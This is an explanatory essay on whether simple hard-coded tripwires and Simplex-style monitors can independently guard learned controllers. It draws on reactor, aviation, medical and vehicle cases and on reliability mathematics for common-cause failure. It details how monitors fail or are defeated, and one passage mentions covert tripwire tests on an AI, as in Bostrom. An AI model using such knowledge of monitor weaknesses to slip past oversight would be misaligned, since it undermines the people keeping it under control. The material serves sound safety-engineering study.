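# Can simple hard-coded tripwires act as an independent safety layer over learned AI controllers?

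## The parts of a monitored system and what independence can mean

A tripwire is a fixed, hand-written rule that compares a measured quantity with a limit and triggers a set response when the quantity crosses it. For example, tripwires shut down a nuclear reactor when its coolant overheats and brake a car when an obstacle comes too close. Engineers now also put tripwires over learned controllers, whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules. They hope the rule will still work when the controller fails. That depends on whether the two fail independently, or whether a single cause, such as a blinded sensor or a hazard nobody thought of, can defeat both at once.

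The question matters because nobody can verify a large learned controller. Conventional safety engineering checks a design against a specification. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) points out that a neural network has no explicit design to check, and that its developers keep retraining it without any record of the changes that a verifier could use. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, still runs into severe problems of scale and specification on large models. Road testing does not fill the gap, because the accident rates required of self-driving cars are too low to demonstrate over any feasible mileage. Yet learned controllers are already on the road. According to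 Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Tesla replaced its older driving code with an end-to-end network, which turns raw sensor data directly into driving commands.

So engineers leave the complex component unverified and instead scrutinize a small one that supervises it while it operates. The general name for this design is runtime assurance. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) states that, in aircraft, the monitor, the switch and the fallback all need a higher level of assurance than the component they surround.

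### From the sensors to the safe state

The simulated car that Terrosi and colleagues studied has all the usual parts of a monitored system. A neural network drives the car. A tripwire (which they, like many sources, call a safety monitor) runs alongside it and reads a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. If the car gets closer to an obstacle ahead than the minimum safe distance and the network does not brake, the tripwire triggers emergency braking.

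The lidar is separate from the sensors that feed the network, an arrangement Terrosi and colleagues describe as good practice. Fenn and colleagues discuss other arrangements, in which the monitor reads the controller's inputs or its outputs. A monitor that reads inputs needs a rule for which inputs the network will mishandle, while one that reads outputs needs a rule for which outputs are safe. The second rule is hard to write without knowing what the network was reacting to. The braking rule needs only the distance, the speed and whether the network is braking.

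The learned controller in this design is a black box, with no separate perception and planning modules whose errors a monitor could catch early. The tripwire can therefore react only to what the car is about to do, which leaves little time. Terrosi and colleagues let the emergency brake act in the last two seconds before a crash. They chose this window based on the simulated car's top speed of 50 km/h, the reaction time and the braking distance. At top speed, the car covers about 28 metres in two seconds. A rule that triggers much later cannot prevent the crash, and one that triggers much earlier will brake for obstacles that the network would have avoided anyway.

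A switch between the tripwire and the brakes takes authority away from the controller. It is easy to overlook, but a good tripwire is useless if the switch discards its signal. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes a similar failure on an Airbus A340 in February 2005. Two engines flamed out over Europe although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumping of fuel between the tanks. Both had known faults, and the one that the system ranked as healthier could not send commands. A separate unit monitored the fuel levels and generated a warning when they fell too low, but the flight warning computer discarded that warning unless both pumping computers had failed, and by its criterion they had not. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false warnings.

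The last part is the safe state, a condition in which the harm in question cannot occur. For a reactor, this is shutdown. For a car, standing still is only roughly a safe state. Terrosi and colleagues note that hard braking can get a car hit from behind, and that this has happened often in road tests of some autonomous vehicles. An aircraft in flight has no comparable state, because switching off a faulty flight controller creates another danger unless something else can fly the plane.

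### The Simplex architecture

Where stopping is not safe, the tripwire has to hand control to a second controller. The best-known design for this is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in the 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) describes it as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) defines its three components. The high-performance controller runs the system in normal operation but is not guaranteed to be safe. The safe controller is simple, and may either just bring the machine to a halt or use classical control techniques. The monitor determines which of the two is in charge.

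*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have a slow program that they have proved correct and a fast one that they cannot verify. The fast program works on the list through a small verified object that lets it move items but not change, add or delete them. When it finishes, a check runs through the list once to see whether the items are in order. If they are not, or if the fast program overruns a time limit, the slow program sorts the list, so the output is correct whatever the fast program does.

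Steering a vehicle is harder, because there is often no quick way to check whether a command is right. Sha instead checks whether the command would keep the vehicle within the stability margin, the region in which the simple controller can keep control. The Simplex monitor rejects any command that might lead outside this region and accepts all others without confirming that they are right. Its limit therefore marks the edge of what the simple controller can recover from, which can be well short of an accident.

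Nesti and colleagues set that limit in two ways. Their first machine was a Furuta pendulum, a pole that a motor has to keep balanced upright. They used mathematics to estimate the set of states from which the safe controller is certain to bring the pole back to balance. Their method always yields a part of the true set, so it errs towards caution. Their second machine was a small rover with a camera and a lidar. It is difficult to write equations that cover every unsafe situation in complex cases like this, so they used simple limits on such things as speed and distance from obstacles, which they call a safety envelope. Both monitors are tripwires in the sense used here, though the pendulum's limit is more elaborate.

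Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex software written for that aircraft. Its secondary controller uses the control laws of the older 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. While the normal controller is flying, the plane should stay within the region that the secondary controller can handle. Neither controller is learned, so the 777 supports the architecture but provides little evidence about neural networks, which may fail in other ways.

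### Missing a danger and acting without one

A tripwire can fail by not acting when it should, which Littlewood and Rushby call a failure of omission, or by acting when there is no danger, a failure of commission. The second is commonly called a false alarm or, in nuclear texts, spurious actuation. Terrosi and colleagues count two kinds of omission. Either the tripwire never detects an obstacle, or it detects the obstacle and brakes but the car still crashes.

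A demand is an occasion on which the safety layer has to act. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a component fails to act correctly on a randomly chosen demand. Terrosi and colleagues use a related measure called coverage, which is the number of crashes the tripwire prevents divided by the number the controller would have caused without it. If the controller alone would have crashed 200 times and the tripwire prevents 180 of those crashes, coverage is 90%.

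False alarms should instead be measured per hour of operation, because they can occur whenever nothing is wrong, which is almost all the time. A monitor that checks its sensors ten times a second, with a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm at each check, will produce one about every 28 hours. Setting the limit so that the car brakes sooner catches more real dangers but also causes more false alarms. Adding a second safety device that can stop the machine on its own has the same two effects. Littlewood and Rushby show that a device added to guard against missed dangers (failures of omission) can itself cause unnecessary stops (failures of commission).

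### Four things called independence

People who call a tripwire independent of the controller may mean that different teams built the two. Separate development guards against one programmer's mistake appearing in both. But both teams usually work from the same description of what the car will encounter on the road. If that description omits a trailer lying on its side, both the tripwire and the controller may be built without any way to handle one.

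Independence may mean separate equipment, with a different sensor, computer and power supply for the tripwire. Separation can also be partial. Nesti and colleagues ran the network and the monitor on a single chip and kept them apart with a hypervisor, a layer of software that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines. A hacked or crashed network then cannot overwrite the monitor, but a power supply failure would stop both. Fenn and colleagues require that no failure of the learned component can cause the monitor to fail, and they think isolation can achieve this in principle. This protection is useful, but it covers only the influence of one component on the other. Both can still be wrong for the same reason, like two thermometers from a badly calibrated batch.

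Independence can also mean that the parts work on different principles, which engineers call diversity. Littlewood and Rushby give the example of nuclear protection systems whose parts respond to different physical quantities, such as temperature, pressure and flow rate. A car whose network uses camera images and whose tripwire uses lidar has some diversity. The lidar still works when there is mud on the camera, but thick fog degrades both sensors.

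Two components' failures are statistically independent when the chance that both fail equals the product of their separate chances of failing. None of the other three kinds of independence guarantees this, and only statistical independence justifies the multiplication that produces attractively low estimates of joint failure.

To see why, treat the controller and the tripwire as two channels, that is, as components each of which can bring the system to a safe state, since the network can brake too. Count as a demand every obstacle that calls for braking. Suppose that separate tests show each channel failing on one demand in 1,000. The chance that both fail on the same demand is then:

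P(both fail) = P(controller fails) × P(tripwire fails, given that the controller has failed)

The tests give the first factor, 1 in 1,000, but not the second, because they measured how often the tripwire fails on demands in general, not on those that defeat the controller. If the failures are statistically independent, the second factor is also 1 in 1,000, and the channels fail together once in a million demands. If the tripwire fails whenever the controller does, the second factor is 1, the joint figure is 1 in 1,000, and the tripwire adds nothing. Testing the channels separately would give the same results in both cases. Littlewood and Rushby use these figures to warn against claiming one in a million. They expect the true joint failure rate to be higher than the product of the two separate rates, since failures of two channels generally go together to some degree.

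Two channels can fail together more often than their separate failure rates suggest, even if they share no parts. Suppose one demand in 100 comes in fog, each channel fails on a tenth of the foggy demands, and neither ever fails in clear air. Each channel then fails on one demand in 1,000 overall. Even if their failures within the fog are unrelated, both fail on one demand in 10,000 (1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10), a hundred times as often as multiplying their overall failure rates would predict. Diversity can also make joint failures rarer than that prediction. If the tripwire failed only in clear air and the controller only in fog, the two would never fail together. Determining which case a real car resembles requires data on its failures, because a wiring diagram doesn't show when each channel fails.

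The second factor in the formula is one minus the coverage. Multiplying the controller's failure rate by this factor is always correct if coverage was measured on the failures of the controller in use. Terrosi and colleagues warn that coverage depends on the controller, so an old measurement may not hold for a new version.

Engineers are tempted to assume independence mostly because it reduces the testing they need to do. Showing with 95% confidence that a channel fails less than once in 1,000 demands takes about 3,000 demands without a failure. Showing that the whole system fails less than once in a million demands takes about three million. If two channels were statistically independent, engineers could run the smaller test on each and multiply the two failure rates.

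### Learned monitors and capability thresholds

Not every monitor over a learned controller is a tripwire. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a separate layer on board the company's robotaxis that verifies the trajectories from its generative driving model. Waymo (2026) calls this layer both independent and AI-based. Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that even the best AI models still hallucinate (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). That is a good reason to add a second layer, but also to ask how far anyone can trust one that is itself AI. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) describes another design, in which a monitor is trained to predict the risk in a component's output from the same inputs that the component receives. Learned monitors of this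 sort may recognise dangers that no one could write down as a rule. But they are as hard to verify as the components they monitor, or nearly so, and the argument from simplicity therefore doesn't apply to them.

In AI policy, "tripwire" has another meaning. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) uses it for an ability, such as guiding a non-expert through making a biological weapon, that would require a developer to have strong protections in place. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) reports that nine of the twelve AI companies with published safety policies set capability thresholds of this kind. People evaluate a model against the threshold and then carry out the response, perhaps over months, so nothing is triggered automatically while the system runs.

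In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom uses "tripwire" in a sense closer to the engineering one. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, describes a tripwire as a test that developers run on an AI system without its knowledge, shutting the system down if its behaviour, its abilities or the content of its processing crosses some boundary. Reactors have similar automatic limits, but Bostrom adds secrecy, which a braking rule does not need.

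There are three main positions on whether a hand-written tripwire is independent of a learned controller. The first is that it is independent, because a rule can be so simple that engineers may reasonably believe it has no faults. Littlewood and Rushby proved that this belief supports a bound on how often the whole system fails. The second is that it is not independent, because safeguards built by separate teams still tend to fail on the same difficult occasions, so engineers cannot simply multiply their failure rates. The third is that it is partly independent, because engineers can assume that some shared failure will remain and work to limit it, as nuclear regulators do with common-cause failures in reactors.

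## The case for yes: a tripwire simple enough to be free of faults

The argument for yes grew out of a licensing problem at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs on about 100,000 lines of software, partly because it also tests its own hardware and manages its backup parts. Littlewood and Rushby report that nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was free of faults. Instead, the primary system was required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired, does far less and needs no software. Hansard's *Sizewell B* records a minister telling Parliament in 1991 that inspectors would not let the operator run the primary software until the operator had made an acceptable safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use.

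The target for the two systems together was one failure in ten million demands. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, breaks this down as typically 1 in 1,000 for the primary system and 1 in 10,000 for the secondary. Multiplying these figures to reach the target assumes that the two systems fail independently, and separate wiring alone does not justify that assumption. The guide reports that the justification relied on the secondary system being simple hardware.

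Littlewood and Rushby's 2012 paper offers an explanation of why simplicity should justify multiplying the probabilities, which is not obvious. They write that one of them had struggled with the Sizewell B assessment in the early 1990s.

### Asking whether the tripwire can fail at all

Littlewood and Rushby quantify the reliability of the kind of design that Sha proposed. They ask how often the complex channel fails, and whether the simple channel has any fault that could ever make it fail when needed. They call a channel without such a fault "perfect".

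A system is perfect, in this sense, if no design fault ever makes it fail critically. Correctness is a stricter standard, because engineers judge it against a detailed list of requirements. A shutdown circuit that lights the wrong lamp on the control panel is incorrect, but it is still perfect if it always shuts the reactor down. A relay in a perfect design can still wear out, but Littlewood and Rushby leave such failures out of the calculation because engineers understand them better and they are rare compared with failures from design faults.

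Regulators would rightly be sceptical of a flat claim that the tripwire is perfect, so assessors instead state a probability that it is imperfect and revise that probability as evidence comes in. A simple tripwire could also work in machines other than reactors. For example, some pacemakers and defibrillators have a small hardware "safety core" behind more complex firmware.

### Deriving the bound

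Suppose that either the learned controller (channel A) or the tripwire (channel B) can bring the machine to a safe state. Let pA be the chance that A fails on a randomly chosen demand. Let pB be the chance that B is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand. This is different from the tripwire's failure rate.

If A handles the demand, the system is safe whatever the condition of B. If A fails and B is perfect, B brings the machine to the safe state. The system can therefore fail only when A fails and B is imperfect. Even then an imperfect tripwire would often work, but nobody knows how often, so Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, which is that an imperfect B fails every time A does. This gives:

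P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)

= P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) × P(B is imperfect)

= pA × pB

The last line replaces "the chance that A fails, given that B is imperfect" with plain pA. The same kind of replacement is a mistake when engineers multiply two failure rates. It works here because "A fails" is an event on one demand, while "B is imperfect" is a fact about a whole design, true on every demand or on none. Learning that the tripwire has a fault somewhere therefore doesn't change the chance that the controller will fail on today's obstacle.

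Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, compare this to drawing balls from two urns. One urn holds every demand the system could meet, with black balls for the demands that defeat A. The other holds every tripwire that a team of this skill could have built with these methods, with black balls for the faulty ones. Building the tripwire is a draw from the second urn, and meeting an obstacle is a draw from the first. The colour of the tripwire ball has no effect on the colour of the demand ball.

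In the foggy road example, the two channels failed together on one demand in 10,000, far more often than multiplying their failure rates would predict. The new bound still holds, because fog can make both channels fail on the same occasions but does not affect whether the tripwire has a fault. A tripwire that fails in fog counts as imperfect even on a clear day, when it works. If assessors know about the weakness, pB is 1 and the bound is pA, or 1 in 1,000, which is well above the true rate. If they only suspect it and put the chance at 1 in 100, the bound is 1 in 100,000.

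Two complex channels lack this advantage because some demands are harder than others for both. Littlewood and Rushby note that the formula for the probability that both fail therefore needs an extra term for this shared difficulty, which engineers can rarely estimate.

In this calculation, a tripwire that works on 999 demands in 1,000 but has a known fault counts as worthless. The bound requires perfection, and a valid mathematical proof is not a substitute. Like perfection, having a proof is a property of the whole design, but a proof shows only that the program meets its specification. If the specification is wrong, a proved tripwire can still fail on a real demand.

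The derivation holds however channel A is built, so channel A can be a neural network or hand-written code. But it does assume that the tripwire's faults don't affect which demands the controller fails on. Training the controller alongside the tripwire can break that assumption.

### Shared causes and claim limits

Assessors never know pA and pB exactly, so they have to estimate both, and a discovery about one channel can change their view of the other. If a car's learned controller brakes late for cyclists during testing, the assessors may wonder whether the developers misunderstood what the car was supposed to do about cyclists, and whether the people who wrote the tripwire misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby argue that the only sound reason for linking the two estimates is that the channels may share a mistake or a mechanism, such as a misread requirement or a common sensor.

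They deal with this by adding a third number, C, for the probability that such a shared cause exists. Again they assume the worst, that if it exists the system is certain to fail. The bound becomes:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × pA × pB

C must be small for the system to be acceptable, so the simpler expression C + pA × pB is almost the same and slightly more cautious.

UK nuclear regulation limits how low a probability of failure from shared causes anyone may claim. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014) generally sets the limit at 1 failure in 100,000 demands for a simple system, but it may have to be 1 in 10,000 or even 1 in 1,000 for a complex or novel one. ONR calls the limit a judgement about what current data and methods can support, and would consider a lower figure in exceptional cases. Littlewood and Rushby think assessors could plausibly put C as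 low as 1 in 10 million when two channels share almost nothing. They still use 1 in 100,000, so that C also allows for any remaining dependence between the two estimates.

| Case | pA | pB | C | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.00002 |
| Tripwire a thousand times more likely to be perfect | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 0.00001001 |
| Very unreliable controller | 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.00031 |
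| Stricter limit on shared causes | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.00101 |

At the starting point, a controller that fails on one demand in 100 and a tripwire with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect (pB) give a system that fails on at most one demand in 50,000. Cutting pB a thousandfold only halves this bound, because C then makes up nearly all of it. Further work on the tripwire is then close to useless, and engineers should look for shared causes instead. Littlewood and Rushby reach the same bound of one in 50,000 in their example, with a better controller (1 in 1,000) and a less certain tripwire (1 in 100).

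The bound also reduces the testing needed. Confirming the controller's figure at 95% confidence takes about 300 demands without a failure, while confirming the whole system's figure directly would take about 150,000.

The table's figure of 0.3 comes from ONR, whose guide limits the claim for a computer-based system to roughly that level unless the operator can justify a better one. A learned controller with no such justification might warrant no better figure, and the tripwire would then have to provide nearly all the safety. Even then, the bound is about 1 in 3,200, far better than 0.3.

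The last row is a bigger problem for the case for yes. "Complex" and "novel" fairly describe a learned controller, and if those traits raise C to 1 in 1,000, the tripwire makes the system about ten times safer than the controller alone, rather than the thousand times safer it would be without C. ONR wrote its limits for reactors, not cars, but there is no obvious reason to expect fewer shared misunderstandings on a public road than in a nuclear plant.

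Even the ordinary limit of 1 in 100,000 is hard to reconcile with Sizewell B's target, which was a hundred times stricter. The Sizewell B calculation multiplied the two systems' figures and added nothing for C. ONR applies its limit to a single safety measure, and asks for at least two independent measures when shared causes stop one from being reliable enough. Littlewood and Rushby apply the limit to the pair, so their approach is more cautious than the calculation that inspired it. They also describe a way to avoid C, which Littlewood worked out with Andrey Povyakalo. Littlewood and Rushby summarize it as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If assessors are 95% confident that pA is below 1 in 10,000, and 90% confident that pB is too, they can be 85% confident that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands. But this leaves a 15% doubt, and the method doesn't show how unreliable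 the system could be if that doubt is justified.

### Does the tripwire have to be hardware?

Littlewood and Rushby expect both channels to usually be software, and they think a claim of perfection can be justified for a small program just as it can for a circuit. ONR is less willing to accept this. Its guide says that, despite much research, it is still an open question whether anyone can show that two complex computer-based systems fail independently enough to multiply their failure probabilities. ONR does not accept a claimed failure probability below 1 in 10,000 for any single computer-based safety system. If two systems together must do better than that, it expects the second to be simple hardware, though it allows exceptions case by case.

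ONR has applied this preference beyond Sizewell B. It concluded that a hardware-based secondary system provided adequate diversity in a later reactor design. In a 2026 consultation draft of its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, ONR still tells designers to avoid complexity in safety systems.

Engineers can hard-code a rule into a programmable chip with a hardware description language. The chip looks like hardware and has no operating system, but ONR treats it like software, because it is about as complex and is designed in a similar way. Most tripwires over learned controllers run on computers, so under the UK's nuclear rules they would not get the credit that the Sizewell B circuit got. ONR's doubt is about pairs of complex systems, and Littlewood and Rushby agree that nobody can simply multiply the failure rates of those. They disagree with ONR about whether a very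 short, proved program still counts as complex once it runs on a general-purpose computer.

### Machines that run all the time

A reactor's shutdown system waits for demands, but a learned controller steers a car or an aircraft continuously. For such machines Littlewood and Rushby count failures per hour. The controller does the work, the tripwire only raises the alarm, and the system fails when the controller breaks a safety limit without the tripwire detecting it:

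Rate of undetected violations ≤ M1 + FA × pB

FA is the rate at which the controller breaks safety limits, and M1 is the rate of undetected violations due to mechanisms that both channels share, such as a common sensor.

Suppose a controller breaks a limit once in 1,000 hours, and the tripwire has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect. If the controller and tripwire share nothing, the bound is one undetected violation in a million hours. If both read the same lidar, and lidar faults cause an undetected violation once in 100,000 hours, the bound rises to about one in 91,000 hours. Making the controller ten times safer then barely changes the bound.

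This formula no longer includes C. Littlewood and Rushby justify the omission by requiring the tripwire to check properties taken straight from the safety case, such as a minimum distance, while the controller follows detailed functional requirements. They consider these jobs different enough for assessors to judge each channel separately. This is the least convincing step in their paper, because the people who wrote the safety case may have overlooked the same hazard as the people who trained the controller. M1 does not cover that possibility, since it counts only shared equipment. Littlewood and Rushby also warn that a perfect monitor is only as good as the properties it monitors. For a learned controller, it seems wiser to keep a term like C.

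Aircraft guidelines already contain a rule like this. They grade software by how much scrutiny it has received, with Level A the highest, and suggest that engineers can build a Level A system from a Level C main channel and a Level A monitor. Littlewood and Rushby offer their result as a mathematical basis for that rule. Their formula for unnecessary alarms is much stricter, because the tripwire alone causes them.

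### Evidence that a tripwire is perfect

The argument depends on whether someone can defend a small value of pB. The best evidence Littlewood and Rushby name combines a very simple design, a formal specification that captures the real safety property, a machine-checked proof that the program meets it, and tests without a failure. They consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible. They chose the cautious end of that range for their example because, they acknowledge, the idea is new and nobody has experience assigning such probabilities.

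A proof suits this purpose because it covers every case, while a test covers only the cases somebody tried. Engineers can also use runtime verification tools to generate the tripwire from its formal requirements, which avoids programming mistakes. The requirements could still be wrong, or the proof could have left something out.

The scope of the proof can matter more than its rigour. A rule that applies the brakes if the distance is below the limit and the car is not already braking may take only a few lines of code. But the distance comes from a lidar with its own software, and the command passes through a switch to the brakes. The claim of perfection applies to the whole channel, so Littlewood and Rushby say that assessors should ask whether the analysis covered only the algorithm, or also the executable code, the sensors and the physical process. The claim would be hopeless for a tripwire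 that needs a neural network to recognise what it is measuring.

The claim is also fragile, because a single failure in the final round of testing shows that the channel is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby say that engineers must then replace the whole channel rather than repair the fault and carry on.

### Settling for almost perfect

Testing is a poor way to bring pB down because it gives only weak support to a claim of perfection. A tripwire that passes a million tests may be perfect or may fail once in a billion demands, and the test results would not be enough to tell which. Zhao and colleagues found in earlier work that if assessors assume very little beforehand, in the worst case their confidence in perfection does not rise at all, even after an endless run of successful tests.

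So they weakened the claim. They call a channel "quasi-perfect" if its probability of failure on demand is below some tiny number ε, small enough that the channel would probably never fail in the lifetime of the machine. A reactor might place two demands a year on its protection system for 50 years. With ε at 1 in 10,000, a quasi-perfect channel has at least a 99% chance of getting through all 100 without a failure. If pB is now the chance that the channel is not even quasi-perfect, the bound becomes:

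P(system fails) ≤ ε × (1 − pB) + pA × pB

Setting ε to zero gives back the original result. The first term is new, and it does not contain pA because a quasi-perfect tripwire can still fail on rare occasions, which may be the same ones on which the controller fails. An ε of 1 in 10,000 would be too large for a system that has to reach 1 in 100,000.

Testing now adds some confidence, though less than one might hope. In one illustration, ε is one in a million and the assessors start with a 22% chance that the channel is perfect, a figure loosely based on an old experiment in which six of 27 programs never failed in testing. The chance that the channel is not quasi-perfect starts at no more than 78%. It is still 74% after 100,000 demands without a failure, and drops to about 0.01% only after ten million. If the assessors instead start at 90%, it falls from 10% to under 5% after 1,000 demands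 and to 2.5% after 100,000. Few developers can run ten million realistic emergencies, so most of the confidence has to come from the simplicity of the design and the proof, before testing begins.

Another of their examples shows how much a small doubt can raise the bound on the system's average failure probability. The assessors are 95% confident that the controller fails less than once in 100,000 demands, and 95% confident that pB is below 1 in 100. Without further information, the bound is 5%, because the remaining doubt allows for the possibility that the system always fails. If the assessors are also certain that the controller fails no more than once in 1,000 demands and that pB is no more than 1 in 10, the bound drops to about five in a million. Such certainty is hard to obtain for a learned controller, which may perform far worse in conditions that were missing from its training.

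### The Therac machines

Two radiation therapy machines, the Therac-20 and the Therac-25, come close to a natural experiment on the value of a simple safeguard. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) and a French partner developed the Therac-20 by adding a computer to an existing machine that could work without one. They kept the older machine's hardware interlocks, which stop the beam when something is in the wrong state, and its separate circuits for monitoring the electron beam. When AECL designed the later Therac-25, it gave software more of the responsibility for safety and chose to leave out some of these mechanisms. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries.

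According to *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, the Therac-20's software also contained the error implicated in the deaths at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, but the machine's hardware interlocks limited the consequences. The error harmed no Therac-20 patients. AECL recalled the Therac-25 in 1987 for design changes that included hardware safeguards against software errors.

The comparison is uncontrolled, because the machines differed in other ways, and it covers only one family of errors in hand-written software. It still supports the central idea, because the interlocks prevented injuries without using any information about the error or the software. Leveson and Turner also found that, because the interlocks prevented any injury, nobody recognised the problem in the Therac-20 until after the Therac-25 accidents. A safeguard that works unnoticed can make the controller look better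 than it is, and so encourage its owners to remove the safeguard. Anyone who puts a tripwire over a learned controller should record every time it acts.

A value of pB is unjustified unless it can be traced to a proof or a test. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and gave no such support for its estimate that the chance of the computer selecting the wrong mode was four in a billion.

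### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The F-16 fighter has a fixed safety rule with a much longer operating record. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System uses navigation data, a digital terrain map and the aircraft's performance to predict whether the jet is about to hit the ground. If it is, the system waits until the last instant, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. Pilots can override it. Air Combat Command says the Air Force's requirements allow the system to act only when the jet would otherwise hit the ground.

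Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* counts 34 crashes between 1992 and 2004, before the system existed, in which US Air Force F-16s with nothing wrong with them hit terrain. The crashes killed 24 people. Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots since it entered service in late 2014. One of those pilots was a student who passed out during a high-speed manoeuvre and came round as the aircraft was already recovering. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the Air Force laboratory that helped to develop the system, counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. The system is still in use. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows technicians servicing its components in March 2026.

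These rescues show that a fixed rule can take control from a failing pilot at the right moment. To know what share of crashes the system prevents, we would also need the number it failed to prevent. AFRL states that it can prevent 98% of fatal crashes of this kind, but this is a developer's estimate rather than a count of outcomes. Lockheed Martin calls the system's algorithms complex, so their success is weak evidence that a tripwire can be made simple enough to be free of faults.

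The other difficulty is that the pilots were human. A pilot resembles a learned controller in that nobody can verify either against a specification, and the rule works whatever the cause of the dive. But the forces that make a pilot faint do not affect a computer, so the F-16 system shares few causes of failure with the pilot it rescues. A learned pilot would not faint, and it might well use the same navigation data as the rule, so one bad position reading could cause both to fail. Zheng and colleagues recommend a Simplex layer for vehicles and drones that use large learned models, with limits that engineers calibrate from test results. In October 2026 they were still presenting it as a research agenda, without an operating record like that of the F-16.

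## The case for no: safeguards built separately still fail together

The F-16's safety rule shares few weaknesses with the pilot it rescues, but two programs responsible for the same machine may share many more, even if their programmers never met. The case against independence starts with experiments in the 1980s that measured how often separately written programs fail on the same inputs.

Those experiments tested a method called N-version programming, in which N teams write the same program from the same specification without talking to one another. A computer then runs every version on each input and takes the majority answer. Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and Liming Chen proposed the method in the 1970s. They borrowed the idea from hardware, where engineers install three copies of a part so that the majority output is still correct if one copy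 wears out. Three copies of one program would all contain the same design faults, so the method uses separately written programs, which might have different faults.

Using several separately written versions of a program was attractive because the calculated chance of them failing together was so small. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) gives an example with three versions that each fail once in a million runs. If the failures are statistically independent, two or more versions fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Engineers were already relying on the idea in the mid-1980s. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions the Airbus A310, where two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the railways around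 Gothenburg, where signals turned red if two programs disagreed.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

John Knight and Nancy Leveson suspected that people who solve a hard problem separately still tend to make the same mistakes. To test this, they had 27 students at two American universities each write the same program, an exercise from an aerospace company. The program reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. It checks 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given size, and produces 241 yes-or-no results along the way.

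The students were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. After a student had tested a program, it had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random cases. The cases were different for each program, because a common test might have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been run on several million. They counted a program as failing on an input if any of its 241 results was wrong. Each input represented an unusual event on the radar, and they estimated that a million such events might correspond to 20 years of use.

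The programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, which is less than 1%. Given each program's failure count, if the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, which is too large to be chance.

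One pair of programs shows how strong the link could be. Version 8, from the University of Virginia, failed 323 times in the million runs, and version 20, from the University of California, Irvine, failed 936 times. Version 20 failed on all 323 of the inputs that version 8 failed on. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably never have failed on the same input.

Some of the mistakes were easy to make. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, a programmer can pick one point and measure the angle between the directions to the other two. The points are in line if that angle is 180 degrees or zero, but more than one student forgot one of these cases. As a result, one program failed on 231 inputs and another failed on 37, all of which were among the 231. Knight and Leveson blamed an incomplete grasp of geometry rather than the specification.

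But programs that share a mistake can still fail on different inputs. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds its numbers. The mistake made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one fail on the same input only eight times. Knight and Leveson later wrote that many of the joint failures came instead from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in quite different parts of the programs. So an engineer who compared two programs line by line for common mistakes could miss the faults that make them fail together.

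### The dispute over the experiment

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, rejected the result. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (Knight and Leveson, 1990) quotes their objections at length. The critics called the programming process casual, considered 200 acceptance cases far too few, and thought the problem too small to allow much variety. Their own study at UCLA, with six programs in six languages and strict rules for the programmers, found only two pairs of identical faults.

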